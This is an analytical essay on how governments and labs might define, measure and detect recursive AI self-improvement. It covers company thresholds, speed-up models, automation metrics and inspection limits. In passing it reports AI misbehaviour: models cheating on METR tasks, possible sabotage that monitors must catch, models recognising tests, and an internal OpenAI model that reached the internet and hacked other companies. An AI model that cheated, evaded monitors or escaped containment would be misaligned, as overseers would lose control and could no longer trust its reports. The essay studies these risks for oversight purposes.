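*Superintelligence Strategy* treats intelligence recursion as an activity. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Its owner then makes 10,000 copies, which together would do the work of a million human researchers. The paper assumes an overall speed-up of only tenfold, or a decade of progress in a year, which leaves generous room for bottlenecks.

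Automated AI research is an activity that happens in a particular place over a particular period, so a spy or an inspector could find evidence of it. But it is hard to say when people have stopped taking part in the research. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group that ran into this problem in October 2026, at an event run by the nonprofit FAR.AI. The group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others suggested conditions ranging from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI, and soon found that they had to clarify what they were allowing.

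Conitzer writes that recursive self-improvement seems to be happening already if it includes a process in which AI does some steps and people do the rest. At the other extreme, people might only obtain hardware and approve the AI's proposals, while the AI does everything else. They might then approve steps they no longer understand because the AI argues that the steps are safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a simple system on a familiar question, an engineer is unlikely to overrule a superhuman AI on the design of its successor.

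A definition can also be too broad. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes "weak" from "strong" recursion and says public debate conflates them. Developers have long used AI to improve AI, but the essay raises alarm only about letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight.

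Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no AI system disclosed by October 2026 sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Their observation suggests asking whether an AI sets the agenda, which is a more usable test than counting the remaining staff because an inspector could check records of who proposed which experiments. The inspector would still find it hard to tell rubber-stamped approvals from real ones.

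### Abilities that a developer could test for

Anthropic describes recursive self-improvement as an "AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", as quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). This refers to an ability that a model could have without anyone using it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, defines the trigger more specifically. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a model meets the policy's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in September 2025, set a similar but lower bar, which a model would meet if it could fully automate the work of any one Google team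 focused on improving AI, also at comparable cost. Including cost makes both definitions more practical, since a model that could replace a researcher only at a hundred times the salary would not change the pace of research much.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. High requires stronger security. Critical means fully automated AI research. One of the two ways a model can reach Critical, which OpenAI labels the leading indicator, is by being able to act as a superhuman research scientist. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

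IFP reports that the AI Incident Reporting Act, a US federal bill introduced in June 2026, would require developers to report any internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. A model could qualify without replacing anyone, so the bill would cover much more than the companies' thresholds do. This breadth is reasonable because the bill would only require a report.

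Definitions based on ability offer the earliest warning, because a developer can in principle test for an ability before putting the model to work. But the test is unusually hard to run. An evaluator can compare a model with a human on a day-long research task, whereas replacing a whole staff requires choosing good questions over many months and noticing when a line of work has failed. A test that long could finish too late for its result to be useful.

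### Rates of progress as a result

OpenAI's other criterion for Critical, which it calls a lagging indicator, is that a model produces a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, and the pace has to last for several months.

If "several" means three, OpenAI would go through about three model generations before it could confirm that the indicator was met. If a government then took 44 days to decide and act, as in the earlier example, the project would advance another generation and a half in that time. Requiring a sustained speed-up protects against a false alarm from one lucky breakthrough, but it leaves less warning time.

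Google DeepMind's framework also had a result-based level, which applied once the company had used a model to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. The framework gave no figure for "substantially".

Anthropic does give a figure. The second way to meet its threshold, according to Zinner, is progress at twice the baseline rate, so that a single year brings what would ordinarily take two. Several conditions restrict it:

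- The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic also notes that this is different from doubling its researchers' productivity. A researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

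The rule about AI's contribution makes sense if the worry is a feedback loop. A company that doubles its progress by buying chips has to buy more to double it again, while one that does it with better AI may be able to spend less on the next doubling. But an outsider would find the rule very hard to check, because it requires estimating how much progress the company would have made without the AI. OpenAI's fixed 2024 baseline is cruder but easier to apply.

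Result-based definitions also depend on a measure of progress. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, points out in the Harvard Gazette interview that people might ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better" for its successors. After a few generations, the benchmarks a government relied on might no longer measure what developers were improving.

Their advantage is that they can detect a speed-up in a laboratory that still employs many people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation.

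### Meeting a threshold by expecting to

Anthropic's threshold applies when the company will "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast is enough. This is meant to avoid the delay of waiting for results. Zinner traces how this worked in Anthropic's filings before its planned stock market listing. On 26 October 2026 the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

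Basing the trigger on a forecast gains time, and a company that knows its next few models can forecast better than anyone else, but outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. A rival government that adopted the same rule would be acting on its spies' account of another country's forecast. The rule would also be easy to abuse, since a government looking for a pretext could always claim that it expects acceleration.

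Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

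The policy now sets out plans for better security, systematic alignment assessments and an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic records critical development work and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, the company doesn't currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to develop new frontier models fully autonomously, and is considering policy changes that would preserve human control.

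The reason for dropping the pledge, familiar from arms races, is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful competitor. But without the pledge, the twofold threshold is a much weaker trigger, because a project that reaches it now carries on with more precautions and more reporting. OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical was stronger on paper, though its threshold was also higher. Kumari (2026) reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said on a company blog that voluntary frameworks may eventually have to become widely mandated standards, with third-party auditors, governments or international bodies involved.

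### Thresholds for governments

IFP proposes such a standard for the United States but doesn't specify a number. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to decide which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and when the risk becomes unacceptable. CAISI's guidelines would also specify how much human oversight each kind of research needs. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would consider ways to move researchers and computing power out of automated research and into safety work, defences for society or ordinary commercial uses of AI.

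This is far milder than sabotage, and IFP says that a "paced" developer might still improve its models much faster than developers do today. IFP doesn't think present automation justifies the measures. It argues for agreeing on thresholds now because much of the dispute is about what will happen. Someone who expects automation to stall can accept a rule that would apply only if it took off, since they don't expect the rule ever to apply. The argument works less well for a threshold like Anthropic's, which can be met on the basis of a forecast, because the two sides would then disagree about the forecast.

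The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian nonprofit, has begun work on the same problem. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement and which "configurations" call for stronger safeguards. This approach would regulate the arrangement of people, models and permissions, so it is closer to the activity definitions than to tests of a single model. The institute acknowledges in its description of the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* that there is "no consensus" on what the oversight should look like.

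### Why the share of automated work gives little warning

The share of research done by AI is a poor guide to how fast the research is moving, which is a drawback of using a high share as the trigger instead of these definitions. Companies already publish figures of this kind, and several laboratories report that AI writes most of their new code, according to Sarma and colleagues.

Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and does that part *k* times faster. People do the rest at their old pace. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* years, so:

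overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. If the AI is 100 times faster than people, it gives these results:

| Share of work automated | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times |
| 95% | 16.8 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
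| 100% | 100 times |

The work that AI has not automated limits the overall speed-up. When AI does half the work, automating one more percentage point raises the speed-up factor by only 0.04. Going from 98% to 99% raises it by about 17, and automating the last 1% doubles it. If the automated share rose by one point a month, an official tracking it would see little change in the pace of research for years, and then most of the acceleration within a few months.

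Under the same formula, with *k* at 100, AI would need to do about 51% of the work to reach Anthropic's published threshold of a twofold speed-up, about 81% for OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, and about 91% for the tenfold speed-up in *Superintelligence Strategy*. In this example, a rival could therefore gain the tenfold advantage while people still did about 9% of the research, which would not yet be a recursion by the paper's definition.

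These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that the tasks follow one another, that the AI's work is as good as the human work it replaces, and that automation creates no new work for people. If checking the AI's output took people 5% of the original project time, the speed-up at 99% automation would drop from 50 times to about 14 times.

The share also has to be measured in time, which companies don't usually report. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, stresses that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. He calculates that coding agents alone had still more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could do, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. One commenter on his note considered a case where coding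 was half the job and the other half was a strict bottleneck. Faster coding could then at most double the useful output of code, so an eightfold rise would mean that people were also writing code they previously wouldn't have bothered to write.

Computing power also limits the speed-up. Experiments and training runs take time on a given set of chips, however fast the researcher thinks. If they account for 20% of a project's time and AI can't shorten them, doing everything else 100 times faster makes the whole project only 4.8 times faster. Such a laboratory could replace every researcher with AI, which would meet OpenAI's leading indicator, and still never reach the fivefold speed-up in the lagging indicator. Good AI researchers might loosen this limit by choosing more informative experiments or finding ways to train the same model with less computing. But they also run on chips, which leaves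 fewer for the experiments.

### When improvement feeds on itself

The formula describes a single speed-up. It cannot show whether that speed-up will lead to another, which is what people usually fear about recursive self-improvement. Better AI makes research more productive, but each advance uses up some of the easier discoveries, so the next one takes more effort. Growth becomes self-sustaining only if the gain in productivity outweighs the added difficulty.

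Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses this as a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for an infection:

*R* = *χa*/*σ*

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI research capability would raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing got in the way. The fraction of this benefit that reaches the next system after testing, integration and training is *χ* (chi), and *σ* (sigma) is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. In this model, capability means how far the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks has fallen.

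Each gain produces a smaller one in the next round when *R* is below 1, so the effect dies away, and a larger one when *R* is above 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, *a* starts at 3, *χ* at 0.5 and *σ* at 2, which makes *R* 0.75. If the laboratory then got better at checking and using AI-written research, so that *χ* rose to 0.8, *R* would rise to 1.2. The process would then be self-amplifying even though the model was no more capable, so an evaluator who tested only the model would miss the change.

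The fraction *χ* also differs from the degree of automation. Burtsev notes that *χ* can be high in a laboratory where many people take part, if they evaluate and use AI contributions efficiently. A fully autonomous system can have a low *χ* if most of its ideas fail when tried. This counts against the activity definitions, which make the absence of people the trigger.

Fast progress does not show that *R* is above 1. Spending more money or hiring more researchers speeds up the whole process but, in Burtsev's basic model, leaves *R* unchanged. More worrying for anyone hoping for a warning, growth can be too slow to notice when *R* is just above 1. With *R* at 1.1 and the slow starting pace that Burtsev assumes, his formula implies that an extra gain would take about 87 years to double. Faster research shortens this, but only up to a point, because each improvement has to go into a new system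 before it can help. If that takes half a year, the doubling time could not fall below about 3.6 years unless *R* rose or the development cycle got shorter.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related condition using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If a 1% better AI made research 0.6% more productive but made the next 1% improvement 1% harder to find, the feedback would be too weak, and research would slow down without outside help. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback is not yet strong enough for research to keep accelerating on its own.

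That judgement is compatible with METR's estimate, summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that Anthropic's models have recently been improving nearly twice as fast as before, because feedback below the critical level can still speed up progress considerably. The last of Anthropic's conditions, that continuing the trend should bring even greater acceleration, comes closest to testing whether the process is sustaining itself. None of the other company thresholds tests this directly.

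Burtsev's model also makes it harder to single out one project as dangerous, because laboratories copy each other, hire each other's staff and use the same tools. Suppose a gain at either of two laboratories produces 0.7 of a further gain there and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory is self-amplifying alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. An inspector who assessed each separately could correctly report that both were below the threshold. Sabotaging one would stop the loop in this example, but in a larger network, removing any single laboratory might not be enough.

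### How long a recursion would take

Estimates vary enormously because nobody has measured the quantities that matter most. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models automation compresses many years of progress into months. Hendrycks and Khoja put most projections of the road to superintelligence at months to years. Burtsev's scenarios show how much depends on the strength of the feedback alone. He keeps everything else the same and varies only *a*:

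| Strength of feedback (*a*) | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The figures in the table are illustrative. Burtsev set the first row so that AGI would arrive in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys, and placed AGI and superintelligence at arbitrary points on his scale. He has no direct evidence for the values of *a*. In the table, feedback affects the later stage much more than the earlier one. The strongest feedback brings AGI forward by less than twenty years and superintelligence by about ninety.

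The fastest scenario allows 0.45 years, or 164 days, after AGI. A government that noticed AGI immediately and needed 74 days in all would have 90 days to spare, provided the process did not pass the point of no return sooner. But *R* is already 3.75 at the start of that scenario, four and a half years before AGI, so someone who could measure *R* would have years of warning instead of the months left to someone who waited for AGI.

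Measuring *R* also takes time. Burtsev says it requires estimates of the feedback and of the growing difficulty of research over successive development cycles. At half a year per cycle, even three cycles would take eighteen months. The estimates would also depend on confidential data from inside the laboratory.

Forecasts of when full automation might begin are somewhat closer together. IFP cites statements by OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders that point to 2028, and a simple METR model in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and formerly led safety at CAISI. Zittrain thinks anyone with a firm timetable is deluded or selling something.

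A recursion could also stop before reaching superintelligence. In Burtsev's model, *σ* keeps rising as researchers exhaust what a given approach can offer, so *R* eventually falls back below 1. With *a* at 3, *R* rises only slightly above 1 and drops below it again well before AGI, though the progress made by then remains. A new architecture or training method could then start another recursion. A government might attack a process that was about to stop on its own, or relax after one recursion and miss the next.

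Hardware could slow the last stage even if the software kept improving. In Burtsev's example, superintelligence needs 100 times the computing power of AGI, and the available computing power grows by about 28% a year. A project with twice the computing power it needed for AGI would have to wait nearly 16 years to run a superintelligence. In his fastest software scenario, the available computing power would grow by only about 12% between AGI and superintelligence, so to avoid a delay the project would need about 90 times the computing power AGI required when it reached AGI. Better algorithms could make the hundredfold requirement much smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

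## How far automated AI research can be measured from inside and outside

A government that adopted one of these definitions might still be unable to tell whether a laboratory had met it, because most of the evidence is in company records. These include records of who proposed an experiment, how long an engineer spent checking an agent's code, and how many chips ran research agents instead of serving customers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics that a company, an auditor or a government could use to track automation from such records.

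Measuring automated AI research means finding out how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and how large the "oversight gap" is. The oversight gap is the difference between how much checking AI-run research needs and how much it gets. For a rival government, the pace of improvement bears on the threat of domination, and the oversight gap bears on the threat of loss of control.

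### Fourteen proposed metrics

Chan and colleagues call only the first two metrics below leading indicators of automation and warn that many of the others are lagging. The finer distinctions in timing are inferences from what each metric records.

| Metric | What it measures | Who holds the data | When it responds | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research evaluations | Scores on coding, experiments and other research tasks | Anyone who can run the model | Before automation | Test tasks are tidier than real research, and answers may have leaked into training |
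| Human–AI trials | People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whoever runs the trial | Before automation | Results depend on the participants' skill and the choice of tasks |
| Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged sabotage that monitors catch | The developer | Before an incident | Staged sabotage may not resemble the real thing |
| Misalignment evaluations | Tendency to deceive, cheat or sabotage | The developer and outside testers | Before an incident | Models may recognise the test |
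| Computing efficiency | Fall in the computing needed for a fixed score | The developer; outsiders for released models | After progress speeds up | AI's contribution is mixed with other causes |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of AI's help | The developer | As habits change | People misjudge their own speed |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choosing research agendas, training runs and releases | The developer | As practice changes | Staff may understate AI's part |
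| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on directing or checking AI | The developer | As practice changes | Thinking away from the screen goes unrecorded |
| Defect reviews | Share of AI-written work that contains errors | The developer | After errors surface | Checks may catch human errors better than AI errors |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | The developer | After the attempt | Undetected attempts don't count |
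| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | The developer; partly public | Late | Firms may keep hiring until AI can do the last tasks |
| Use of computing | Split between training, experiments, internal agents and customers | The developer; rough outside estimates | As work moves to agents | Customer demand also changes the split |
| Computing's share of spending | Computing costs as a share of research costs | The developer | As work moves to agents | Bigger training runs and dearer chips also raise it |
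| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | The developer | When the rules change | Practice may differ from the rules |

When a research evaluation compares AI with people, the result depends heavily on how much time each gets. Tom's Hardware reports that on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks from METR, the best agents beat human experts when both had two hours, but the experts did better at eight hours and scored about twice as high at 32 hours. Newer models do better over long periods. IFP describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days. The agents in that project had a score to improve, which much research lacks.

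Surveys are easy to run but can be badly wrong. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview, then unreleased, gave them about four times the output. In August the company still didn't believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Both could be true, since higher output doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount. But METR, reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these. People also stop noticing the help as they get used to their tools, and they may leave out tasks that AI has taken over completely because they no longer think of them as part of their job.

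The financial metrics are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on research staff and $3 billion on computing, so computing is 75% of the total. If a much larger training run raises the computing bill to $9 billion, that share goes up to 90% even though nobody has automated anything. Headcount may even grow as automation advances, because the people who do the parts of the research that AI can't do become more valuable. A company may hire more of them until shortly before AI can replace them.

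The survey of high-stakes decisions and the permission lists come closest to addressing who sets the research agenda. Chan and colleagues suggest making the survey part of the sign-off for each major decision. Staff would record whether AI had generated the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. This is a good idea, but it relies on honest answers.

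Some of the metrics are much more useful together. If a company recorded fewer attempts at subversion, its models might have become safer or better at hiding them. Testing the same monitors with staged sabotage would help show which. A company that gave AI more say in important decisions while finding more defects in the AI's work would have good reason to worry, even if neither change looked alarming alone.

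### Anthropic's index

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

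Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5.

Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and had its own models rate the work. Work that leaves little written trace is hard to rate, and a model may give another model too much credit. The index could also rise because staff have learned to write broader prompts and leave agents alone for longer, which might reflect their trust in the agents as much as the agents' ability. These problems seem unlikely to explain the whole rise, but they make the exact figure doubtful. Campbell (2026) writes in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that other laboratories could reproduce the index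 with third-party validation, which would help.

The company also published figures on oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked every action before it went ahead and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 for further automated review, and people see around 50 of the most serious cases. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents are behaving well or that the monitor is missing things. The red-teaming metric could distinguish between these explanations, because it measures how much staged sabotage a monitor catches.

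During one week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research and about 12% of its computing for AI-driven research. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj relays the company's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing.

The evidence above covers who does the work and who checks it. There is much less published evidence on how fast the work advances, the subject of Anthropic's own threshold. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, the company stated that no sustained twofold acceleration had occurred. Its announcement of 10 November doesn't contradict this, because it rested on a forecast. But a government relying on the September statement would have found the company's assessment changed 49 days later, fewer than the 74 days needed in the earlier example.

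### OpenAI's automated intern

In *Research acceleration*, a post of 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is more modest than the word "automated" suggests, since people still set the priorities, judge the results, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a model.

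By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents ran for less total time than its people worked. Running time doesn't measure how much useful work the agents did. Each active experimenter was also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company notes that the computing power available to them had also grown a great deal.

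Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with faulty experiments. These changes may be more convincing than test results because they are harder to dismiss as a product of a test's design. However, they concern troubleshooting, not the choice of what to study.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over the latest six months people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figures leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably include some of the most open-ended research. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so success rates may rise partly because they have learned which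 requests work.

The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), draws a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's data and reads the company's results on real research tasks as flat. Even if he is right, researchers' daily work could have changed a lot. OpenAI itself expects bottlenecks to make overall progress lag behind its usage figures.

### Where independent tests run out

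In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to a researcher's whole job by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and people may judge rival versions of their own work harshly. Still, the result fits OpenAI's figures, in which agents do well on defined tasks and need people for the rest.

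It is also hard to tell from test scores whether progress has sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic calculated how much faster its own models had been improving on such an index since a chosen turning point, and the answer depends greatly on the choice:

| Turning point | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 times |
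| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 times |

The larger figure depends on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The same data could support either answer to whether Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast. IFP reports that Epoch's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

METR's time horizon is perhaps the best-known independent measure of how much a model can do alone. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For Mythos Preview, METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. It considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, because it has too few hard tasks to find where the strongest models start to fail.

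Sixteen hours is only two working days, but Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), expect that high degrees of automation will require AI to complete tasks that take people several months. METR's current tasks would therefore become too short to measure models long before the models reach that level. METR could add longer tasks, but somebody has to design them, and skilled people may have to spend weeks doing each one for comparison.

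The measurement is less reliable when the model cheats. METR's time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 11.3 hours to more than 270, a 24-fold range, depending on how it scores the attempts in which the model cheated. If horizons double every seven months, the figure IFP gives, that range covers more than two and a half years of progress. At a doubling time of four months, which is closer to recent estimates, it covers a year and a half. Two inspectors could therefore run the same tests on the same model and report values this far apart if they scored cheating differently.

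In an essay that 53AI reposted, Anthropic argued that people can't tell from public benchmarks how much AI systems are speeding up AI development, and that they need direct evidence from inside the companies.

### What a foreign government can see

A foreign government without spies or cooperation can still track a laboratory's publications, hiring, computing use and releases. Each is probably a worse guide now than it was a few years ago.

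OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail in 2020, as Google did its scaling laws in 2022. According to IFP, developers have disclosed very little since then, so one that hides its methods no longer stands out from its competitors. If a laboratory that still published stopped abruptly, that might be a sign of automated AI research, but commercial secrecy would explain it just as well.

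Outsiders can see some of a company's hiring on sites such as LinkedIn. Toner and colleagues suggest that a company that laid off junior research engineers while recruiting research scientists might be expecting AI to take over the engineering. But if automation came quickly, the company could sideline its staff before it changed its hiring, and outsiders would see the evidence too late.

Outsiders can roughly estimate a company's computing power from its spending, although in 2024 many developers stopped disclosing how much they used for pre-training. It would be more informative to know how much computing power goes to internal research agents compared with customers, but outsiders can't easily see this split because a company can use the same chips for both.

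A laboratory's total computing use can hide large shifts between projects. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, OpenAI's allocation of computing to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed. Researchers moved to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the loss. The total therefore fell by only about 2%. A foreign analyst with a perfect record of the total would hardly have noticed the sharp cut to OpenAI's most sensitive work. A laboratory could presumably also move computing into automated research without noticeably increasing its total.

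The pace of releases is an even less reliable guide. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and a laboratory whose best model is speeding up its own research has a reason to keep that model to itself for longer. Releases might then slow down while internal progress accelerates. Toner and colleagues would like companies to disclose the gap between their internal and public models, which outsiders can't work out from releases alone.

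Effects on the rest of the economy could also come late. An AI that excels at AI research may need new data, or time for physical trial and error, before it can do much in medicine or manufacturing. That delay could give governments time to respond, but only if they can detect the AI's progress without waiting for its visible effects.

Espionage can fill some of these gaps. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to set up a joint organisation to watch Chinese technology and warn of imminent risks from Chinese AI development. Its targets would include Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leads and the laboratories' computer systems. For this trigger, a week of stolen internal messages might well be more useful than years of satellite photographs, since Anthropic used such messages to build its index.

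### Reporting duties and evaluators on site

A government can ask its own country's laboratories for information, but so far the law requires them to disclose very little. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act oblige frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover their internal models, but neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research. According to IFP, neither would have obliged OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Toner and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

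The FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill introduced in July 2026, would go further by requiring developers to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. That deadline is much shorter than the 30 days allowed for detection in the earlier example. But a gradual speedup in research involves no incident, so it would appear only in the regular summaries.

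Experts who want more transparency disagree about how much to make compulsory. IFP would require reports on risk management and incidents but let companies decide whether to publish their automation figures. Some of the former officials at CSET's workshop spoke well of what companies already tell the government informally, and a strict legal duty could put lawyers in charge of what gets shared. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive metrics in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but be nearly useless for this trigger, which has to identify a single project.

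Self-reported figures also become less trustworthy when companies have something to gain or lose from them. A company may understate how much it has automated to avoid intervention, or exaggerate it to attract investors. If a foreign government announced that it would sabotage any laboratory above a certain level of automation, it should expect laboratories above that level to report figures just below it.

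Evaluators who work inside the company could check the figures. Anthropic plans to embed third-party evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics like those in its September post. IFP proposes a similar role for the government, with CAISI placing its own staff in frontier companies.

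METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers accelerate.

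That motive is reasonable, but it points to a problem that better procedures may not solve. The facts that best show how a laboratory has sped up its research would often let a competitor do the same. Within one country, a trusted evaluator can examine these facts and keep them confidential. Between rival countries, the government that most needs convincing is the one the company least wants to show them to. The Chinese government would have little reason to accept an American evaluator's conclusion about an American company if the company had removed most of the supporting evidence.

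Access to internal records doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain about how much faster the research was going. A foreign intelligence service with a few stolen documents will probably do worse.

### Would a recursion be discernible?

CSET's July 2025 workshop brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Most of those with strong views expected either rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people, or slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short in important ways. Participants broadly agreed that an extreme acceleration was possible, and that it could happen secretly inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside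 it.

New data may not settle the argument, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence. When models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, one side sees a limit on their general intelligence, while the other blames clumsy software that will soon be fixed. When AI takes over more research tasks, some see a sign that progress will continue, while others think companies are using up the tasks that are easiest to specify and check before progress stalls. Toner and colleagues conclude that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

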